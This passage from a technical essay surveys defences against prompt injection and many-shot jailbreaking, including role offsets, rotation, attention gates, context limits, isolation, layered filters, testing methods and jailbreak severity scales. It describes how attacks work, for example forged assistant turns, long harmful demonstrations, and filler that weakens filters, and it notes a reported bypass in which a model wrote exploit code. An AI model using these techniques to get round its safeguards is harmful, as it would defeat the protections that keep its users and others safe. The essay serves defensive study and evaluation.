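In the same study, learned offsets gave no consistent gain in separation, hardly reduced the success of attacks hidden in data, and slightly increased the success of direct attacks on three of four tests. Zverev and colleagues' probes suggest a reason: the offsets separated instructions from data perfectly at first, but in later layers the separation fell to about the level of a standard model. With rotation, it stayed higher throughout.

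The two studies got very different results on fake completions. Llama-2-13B with learned offsets resisted 40% of them when Wu and colleagues trained it, but only about 1% when Zverev and colleagues did. The groups used different versions of the training data and different training settings, so the benefit of learned offsets may depend on details that an operator can't predict. Results for rotation also varied between models. Zverev and colleagues' averages imply that it resisted about 9% of fake completions on Llama 2 7B, 15% on Llama 3.1 8B and 77% on Mistral 7B.

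### Repeating the signal at every layer

If later layers lose a signal added at the input, a designer can keep adding it. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, give each layer its own set of learned offsets. At layer j, a token with activation x and privilege level k becomes

x′ = x + sⱼ(k)

where sⱼ(k) is that layer's offset for that level. They use one level for system and user instructions, another for data and another for the model's response. On Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers and one more set of offsets after the last, this takes about 0.4 million parameters, or 0.005% of the total.

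Unlike Zverev and colleagues, who deliberately avoided doing so, Kariyappa and Suh trained their models on examples of prompt injection. They trained each model either to reproduce good answers or to prefer good answers to bad ones. After this training, all three ways of marking the source stopped nearly all handwritten attacks. To find a difference between the three, Kariyappa and Suh used an optimisation program with access to the model's weights to search for text that would make the model obey the injected instruction.

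| Model | Training | Markers only | Offsets at input | Offsets at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Reproduce | 38% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reproduce | 88% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reproduce | 77% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Prefer | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prefer | 32% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prefer | 13% | 4% | 2.8% |

Offsets at every layer had the lowest attack success rate in all six comparisons, which is good evidence that repeating the signal helps. The type of training often mattered as much. On Qwen2.5-7B, switching to preference training lowered the rate for input offsets from 36.6% to 7.7%, well below the 22.6% for offsets at every layer with the other type of training. Side effects were mostly small, though one model's quality score fell by 4.2%.

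These results can't show whether layer-wise offsets are better than rotation, because Kariyappa and Suh did not test rotation and used different training and attacks. The two methods could be combined.

### When the attacker is the user

All three designs need someone to label the text before the model reads it. An email program can do this easily, because the user's request comes from one place and the emails from another. The main objection to using these designs against jailbreaks is that in a chat, the attacker is the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), which introduced the separation score, treats jailbreaks as a different problem from poor separation. Zverev and colleagues likewise leave out general chatbots, where the system would have to work out the role of each passage as it ran.

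ASIDE's results on direct attacks, which imitate hostile users, do not fully answer the objection, because the researchers entered the attack text as data and only the system message as an instruction. An operator can do the same in a translation tool, where users supply text to translate and never give orders. But a general assistant that treated everything its users wrote as data would not do what they asked.

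How much separation could help against many-shot jailbreaking therefore depends on where the demonstrations are.

Separating trusted from untrusted text has the best chance of working when the demonstrations arrive in a document. Suppose a user uploads a file of 300 fabricated exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then types a harmful request of their own. The operator's software can label the file as data, which gives the model a signal that distinguishes the demonstrations from the request. But the existing tests check whether a model obeys a command in the data, and a model could ignore every command in the file and still learn to comply from the examples.

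Harmless examples often arrive in files too. If separation stopped the model from learning from any examples in data, a firm could no longer upload a spreadsheet of sorted complaints and ask the model to sort the rest. The operator could avoid this by labelling the firm's own examples as instructions, if the software can verify who supplied them.

When a user message contains a fake dialogue, the demonstrations and the request come from the same person. ASIDE would leave all of this text unrotated, and Kariyappa and Suh's design would give it the same privilege level as the system message. Both Wu and colleagues' offsets and Kariyappa and Suh's would still label each token differently from the model's real output, so the model would have some evidence that it did not write the fake replies. That might reduce role confusion, but it would not stop the model from learning from the user's examples,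 which users normally want it to do.

An operator could instead use a detector to find passages that look like dialogue and mark them as data. The detector would have the same weaknesses as any other filter. It might also mark the forum moderators' examples as data, since they are a list of messages and replies, and so make the model worse at learning the labels in them.

In a long conversation, a model may have complied with many borderline requests before it receives a clearly harmful one. Separating trusted from untrusted text doesn't help in this case, because the model did write those earlier replies and they are correctly labeled as its output. However, customers who submit a conversation history through a developer interface can invent the assistant's side. An operator that stores its own record of each conversation could label as output only the text that the model generated. An invented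 history would then be more like fake dialogue in a user message, and the same problem would remain.

No published study appears to test learned offsets, rotation or layer-wise signals against many-shot jailbreaking. The three studies used single-turn prompts, so their results provide little evidence about long conversations. These designs might still work against many-shot jailbreaking, but a lower rate of prompt injection doesn't necessarily mean a smaller exponent for harmful demonstrations.

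### What happens to harmless examples

There is more evidence about harmless examples. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, a newer reasoning model from OpenAI. They compared the modified and original models on ordinary test questions, with and without solved examples in the prompt.

| Test | Solved examples | Original | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
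| MMLU-Pro | 0 | 72.0% | 71.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 5 | 68.3% | 52.1% |
| MMLU | 0 | 83.0% | 83.2% |
| MMLU | 5 | 82.3% | 74.1% |
| GSM8K | 0 | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| GSM8K | 8 | 95.6% | 93.6% |

With no examples, the two models were nearly equal. Five examples lowered the ASIDE model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of specialist knowledge, by almost 20 points, compared with about 4 points for the original model. All the text in these prompts counted as trusted, so the rotation was inactive and the loss must have come from the retraining. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the training data was too narrow, because it contained only single exchanges without solved examples.

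The results were less worrying on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Eight examples raised the ASIDE model's score by 2.3 points and the original's by 4.2, so the ASIDE model could still use examples for some tasks. But a defence against harmful demonstrations should not make a model perform worse when it sees five harmless ones, and a developer would need to fix this before using ASIDE for work that depends on in-context learning. The ASIDE model did even worse at tool use, where it rarely produced usable tool calls and completed only 10% of the tasks on one benchmark and almost none on three others.

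### Limiting attention to untrusted text

Other designs restrict how far untrusted text can affect the model, or how much of it the model sees. The evidence for them varies.

| Option | Evidence as a defence |
|---|---|
| Role offsets, rotation and layer-wise signals | Tested on other attacks |
| Learned limits on attention | Tested on other attacks |
| Shorter context window | Tested, by varying the length of many-shot attacks |
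| Recurrent or windowed memory | Only proposed |
| Keeping untrusted text from the deciding model | Tested on other attacks |

Shilov and colleagues developed learned limits on attention. Their method gives each attention head a gate for each source of text, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of that source before the weights are scaled to sum to one:

weight of token j ∝ gate(source of j) × exp(score of j)

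If a head divides its attention equally between a user's request and an instruction hidden in a web page, gates of 1 for the user and 0.1 for the page change the shares to 1/1.1, or 91%, and 0.1/1.1, or 9%. Each head has its own gates, so heads that help the model follow instructions can give the page little attention while others still attend to it. Training changes only the gates, which total 46,080 numbers in a model with 70 billion parameters.

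The method blocked most attacks even when the attacker learned from its failures. Shilov and colleagues trained a language model to rewrite injected instructions until they worked. The strongest version of this attacker succeeded 97% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B, 85% against the same model after a leading form of safety training for prompt injection, and 10% against the model with gates. On Llama-3.3-70B, the corresponding rates were 99%, 82% and 1%. The gates reduced few-shot performance only slightly, from 68.3% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro with five examples.

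An attacker with access to the weights could still break the gated model, but needed about three times as much computation to succeed half the time. Shilov and colleagues designed this attack to defeat the gates, so the result is more convincing than one from a fixed set of attacks.

A many-shot attack could be harder to stop because it can compensate for low weight with more text. If the demonstrations' effect depends on their total weight, n demonstrations behind a gate g have the effect of g × n ordinary ones. The power law, with K at zero, then becomes

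NLL = C · (g·n)^(−a) = (C · g^(−a)) · n^(−a)

The gate raises the intercept and leaves the exponent unchanged. With g at 0.1, an attacker needs ten times as many demonstrations, whatever the exponent. Only a gate close to zero would stop an attacker from succeeding by adding more demonstrations, and it would have to be closed in every head the demonstrations act through. If those heads also help the model read documents, closing the gate would make the model worse at reading them. Real models may not follow this calculation, since it treats all heads alike, but it gives developers a reason to measure the whole curve.

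The gates would do almost nothing in a chat, because Shilov and colleagues normally class system text, user text and the model's own replies as trusted. If all the text in a prompt has the same source, the gates cancel out and the model computes exactly what it did before. Only the chat-format tokens have a separate gate.

### Shortening the context window

A shorter context window works no matter who the attacker is, because it limits the number of demonstrations. A 4,000-token limit would fit about 11 demonstrations of the length that Anil and colleagues used. With that many, most of their attacks on the misuse questions would fail, but attempts to obtain insults would still succeed about half the time.

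A milder limit on input length can help a model that becomes unreliable near the end of its context window. In Kim and colleagues' tests with a plain opening instruction, harmful demonstrations usually succeeded on Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B when they filled the window, but rarely when they filled half of it. An operator of either model could have prevented most of these attacks by limiting input to 64,000 tokens.

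Limiting the length of user text is a problem for people with long documents, but not every product needs a million tokens. An airline's customer service assistant could allow users a few thousand tokens per conversation and still let the operator add a long manual. The limit has to apply to the whole conversation, since an attacker could otherwise spread the demonstrations over many messages.

### Models with a limited memory

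Some language models restrict each position's direct access to earlier text. With windowed attention, a position can draw on only a fixed span of preceding text at each layer. A recurrent model processes the text in order and keeps a summary of fixed size. Either design might lose information from the demonstrations in a many-shot jailbreak, but nobody appears to have tested either as a defence.

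Old text can still influence a model that uses windowed attention, because the far edge of a layer's window can hold information that the layer below carried forward from an earlier position. With 40 layers and a window of 4,000 tokens, information could travel as far as 160,000 tokens.

For a recurrent model, the effect depends on how the summary changes. Suppose the model keeps a running average m of the demonstrations and updates it with each new vector v:

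m ← 0.9·m + 0.1·v

The newest demonstration has a weight of 0.1, and one 20 demonstrations earlier has a weight of about 0.012. After many demonstrations, the weighted average is as precise as an equally weighted average of (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 19 demonstrations. In Anil and colleagues' toy model, the attack would therefore not become much more effective after a few dozen demonstrations. But the model would also stop learning from harmless examples by then, and performance on some harmless tasks continues to improve beyond 2,000 demonstrations.

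A recurrent model could also learn not to forget the demonstrations. It can average any number of them equally by storing the average and a count. The lesson "this assistant answers everything" takes little memory, while the facts in a long report take a lot. A model with a small memory might therefore forget the report and keep the lesson, which is the opposite of what a defender wants.

### Keeping untrusted text from the deciding model

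An operator can also leave the model as it is and control which text reaches it. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a system that does this, CaMeL, in 2025 and tested it against prompt injection. One model sees the user's request and decides what to do, while a separate model reads the untrusted text and can't take actions. Ordinary software passes information between them and checks each action against a policy. Pant and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover systems that use an external policy to decide which actions to allow, because that decision doesn't depend on how a model represents untrusted text.

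If an email contained 300 harmful demonstrations, the model that decides which actions to take would never read them. The model that reads the email could still learn from them and write something harmful, but it couldn't send a message or delete a file. Isolation therefore protects better against harmful actions than against harmful text, which is usually what an attacker wants from many-shot jailbreaking. The operator would still need to filter anything the reading model writes for the user.

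Isolation can also be too strict. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that much of an agent's value lies in acting on new information, such as a changed meeting time in an email. Untrusted text can do harm even without instructions, for example by supplying a false account number that the agent uses in a payment. Like the designs inside the model, isolation helps little in a chat, where the deciding model has to read the attacker's message to find out what the user wants.

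## Combining the defences and testing the result

Isolation, like every other defence, stops some attacks and misses others, so an operator will usually want more than one layer. A second layer helps to the extent that it stops attacks the first one misses.

Suppose a safety-trained model complies with 20% of attacks and a filter misses 5%. An attack succeeds only if both fail:

P(success) = P(model complies) × P(filter misses, given that the model complies)

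If the failures are independent, the filter misses 5% of the attacks that work on the model, so 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of all attacks succeed. But if the model complies with every attack that the filter misses, the filter misses 25% of the attacks that work on the model, and 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of all attacks succeed, the same as with no safety training. If the model refuses every attack that the filter misses, none succeed. From the two error rates alone, we can conclude only that the combined rate is between 0% and 5%.

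### Why one long prompt can defeat both layers

Differences in prompt length tend to make the defences fail on the same attacks. In this invented example, half the test attacks are short and half are long, and the defences fail independently within each half.

| Attacks | Model complies | Filter misses | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Long | 38% | 9% | 3.42% |
| All | 20% | 5% | 1.72% |

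The averages are the same as before, but the combined rate is 1.72% instead of 1%, and an attacker who sends only long prompts succeeds 3.42% of the time. The 5% ceiling applies only to the mix of attacks in the test, so this attacker could exceed it. If the failures on long prompts coincided completely, 9% of long attacks would succeed.

A long prompt can get past both the filter and the model's safety training because the same text affects both. Harmful demonstrations make the model more likely to comply, and their length makes many filters less accurate. Harmless filler can also weaken the model's refusals while making the harmful request a smaller share of the text the filter checks.

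An operator can reduce the overlap by choosing layers that depend on different text, for example by pairing a prompt filter with an answer filter whose input excludes the demonstrations. A second prompt filter trained on the same examples as the first would add much less.

To measure the overlap, a tester has to run each attack with the filter switched off and record whether the model complied, then record whether the filter caught the same attack. Out of 1,000 attacks, the model might comply with 200 and the filter might miss 50. The combined defence fails on the attacks that appear in both groups, and the tester has to count these directly rather than estimate them by multiplying the two rates.

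Extra layers also add refusals of harmless requests, up to the sum of the layers' separate rates.

### Deciding what counts as harm, and who is attacking

A test needs a written list of what the defence should block. Anthropic's list for the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 has four categories, which Anthropic published with long lists of examples:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
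|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing | Block until access controls improve |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission, so their requests can look exactly like a criminal's. Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, which a filter can't establish from the text alone. Without a list of such borderline cases and how the defences should handle each one, evaluators can't tell whether blocking a penetration tester is a success or a false alarm. A low attack success rate might then mean only that the test consisted of obvious cases.

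Some tests deliberately leave out the hard cases. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index limited to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This limit makes scoring easier, but a good score is weak evidence of how a system handles penetration testers.

The tester also has to specify the attacker's access, since a chat window, a developer interface and downloaded weights allow different attacks. Artificial Analysis therefore tests proprietary models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. A company that tests only its chat application may conclude that nobody can forge the assistant's replies, even though its developer interface lets any paying customer do so.

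### Varying demonstrations and filler separately

The tester then needs two series of prompts containing the same harmful requests. One series adds harmful demonstrations, for example 0, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024, and the other adds the same number of tokens of harmless text. Both should extend to the longest prompt the product accepts, with the request at the end of some prompts and in the middle of others. *LongGuard*'s control with repeated harmful text served a similar purpose for filters.

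Tests should vary both the demonstrations and the filler. If only the demonstrations vary, a filter that recognises long runs of harmful exchanges can look like complete protection, although it would miss a single harmful request placed after a novel. Varying only the filler doesn't test whether the model still learns from harmful examples. Some demonstrations should also cover harms outside the filter's policy, which the filter is supposed to ignore.

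The test needs enough attacks at each prompt length to rule out a low success rate. If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 3%, since a 3% rate would produce no successes in 100 independent attempts about one time in twenty. Ruling out a 1% rate with the same confidence takes about 300 attacks without a success. At a million tokens each, those prompts would total 300 million tokens, which makes it very tempting to test short prompts and assume the result holds for long ones.

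### Fitting the curve as well as counting successes

Suppose two defended models refuse every attack at 16 and at 64 demonstrations. Between those lengths, the NLL of a prepared harmful answer falls from 400 to 200 in model A and from 400 to 390 in model B. Both models get a perfect score if we only count successful attacks, but A's exponent is 0.5 and B's is about 0.02. If the curves continued with K at zero, the NLL at 1,024 demonstrations would be 50 for A and 371 for B.

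A tester should fit the curve to the results from all but the longest prompts, then check whether it predicts the results from the longest ones. This check matters most for a model trained on attacks of limited length.

The exponent describes only the model. A filter can block an answer even when the model assigns it a high probability, so the tester also needs to measure the filter's unsafe recall at each length and count successful attacks on the whole system. The count is also necessary because NLL can fall steadily while the model keeps refusing. A customer who rents a model may not have access to token probabilities. In that case, the best substitute is to measure the success rate at many lengths and check whether it is still rising at the longest.

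### Checking harmless work

A system that refused every prompt above 10,000 tokens would pass all of these tests against long attacks. Detecting this requires harmless test prompts that are as long as the attacks and resemble them. Scale AI's benchmark *Fortress* pairs each of more than 1,010 adversarial prompts with a harmless counterpart and scores risk and over-refusal separately. A tester could do the same for long prompts by pairing a prompt of 300 harmful demonstrations with the forum moderators' 300 labelled messages.

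A single score for both kinds of error can hide a large difference between systems. Artificial Analysis averages the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, giving the refusal rate more weight. If the refusal rate counted double, a system that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 90. A system that refused 99% and answered 72% would also score 90, although it would refuse almost three times as many harmless requests.

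Harmless in-context learning needs a separate test. The task should follow a rule that the model can't already know, such as a firm's own categories for complaints. The test should compare accuracy with 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples before and after adding the defence. If accuracy no longer rises with the number of examples, the defence has probably reduced the attack's success rate by weakening in-context learning in general. An over-refusal test would not reveal this, because the model would still answer but choose the wrong category.

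### Letting testers adapt

A fixed set of attacks shows how well a defence works against attackers who don't know about it. Testers should also be told what the filter reads, where it blocks and what text the operator adds, and have time to revise their attacks after each failure.

Skilled testers can find far more jailbreaks than an automated search. FAR.AI drew on more than 60 published jailbreak techniques to run 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports that the random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert-guided attacks produced 385 on Grok and 231 on Gemini.

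Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood both kinds of attack, but FAR.AI tested them with techniques that were already public, and it describes the standard it published with the results as a minimum. One version of Constitutional Classifiers held throughout a reward programme, but experts later found a way past it, so even a well-paid search can miss a weakness.

Real attackers can also keep trying after a refusal. Cisco researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, xAI and others in conversations of several turns, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that no model was completely safe. Cisco argues that most safety tests understate the risk because they use single prompts, whereas real attackers use longer conversations.

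Cisco sells security products for AI applications, so it benefits when customers conclude that a model's own safeguards are inadequate. Infosecurity Magazine's account gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how large the effect is. A conversation also gives the attacker several chances, so part of the difference comes from trying more often unless the comparison allows the same number of single prompts.

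In late 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers single-turn and multi-turn attacks, put the chance of breaking the chemical weapons safeguards in one attempt at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Over 20 independent attempts, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would be 25% and 69%, respectively. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. This supports Cisco's general point, though Gray Swan is itself an AI safety startup.

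A multi-turn test for many-shot jailbreaking should let attackers spread demonstrations across a conversation and should count the whole conversation as one attempt. A filter that checks each message separately could pass every single-prompt test and still fail to detect demonstrations spread across several messages.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The bypass that Amazon researchers reported in June 2026 led to the withdrawal of Fable 5. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. The export controls of June 12 barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the more capable model it is built on. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time,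 so it suspended both models for all users.

Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company said, the model might give information too vague to help an attacker (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the safeguards. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

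The 99% figure shows that the repair worked against one known technique, but testers who adapted to the new classifier might still find ways around it. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit further potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

Because of the incident, harmless users lost the model for 19 days. It came back with a safety margin so wide that, according to Anthropic, a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier. The application sends blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and RANE (2026) reports that the blocked requests would include some routine coding and debugging. As with chemists, an average over all users would understate the effect on programmers.

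The bypass was probably not serious enough to justify this. Techzine notes that less capable models, including the openly available Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It agrees with Anthropic that the bypass was minor at most, but admits that it knows few of the details. The government evidently considered the bypass more serious, and there was no agreed scale for comparing the two judgements.

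### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Outside researchers have the same problem when they report a jailbreak. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which reports jailbreaks to developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers listen but dispute the severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

Anthropic proposed a severity scale in July 2026, and by November the Frontier Model Forum had released version 1.0 of a similar one, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit, and its *The AI Security Landscape* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. Its framework rates successful jailbreaks of a model's cybersecurity safeguards on four scales from 0 to 3, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*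 describes as follows:

| Scale | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | Similar to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, with no redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can automate the task with little effort |
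| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The scales measure severity and likelihood, and the scores add up to a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the result. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak with no capability gain gets the lowest rating, however easy it is to use. Under the same draft, reviewers can raise a provisional rating but can't lower it.

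Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A rating can therefore fall even if no defence has improved. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with it.

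The framework covers only cyberattacks, so it can't be used to rate a many-shot attack that obtains help with a biological weapon. It is also provisional. The Forum invited comments until December 21, 2026 and advised against relying on it in the meantime.

Even within cybersecurity, the scales would be a poor measure of how well a defence resists many-shot jailbreaking. The technique has been public since 2024, so it would probably get the highest score for ease of discovery whatever the developer did. If a defence raised the number of demonstrations an attacker needed from 64 to 1,024, the rating might hardly change, because a novice can paste a long prompt almost as easily as a short one. The framework also rates only jailbreaks that someone has found, so a system with no rating may be secure or may not have been tested thoroughly.
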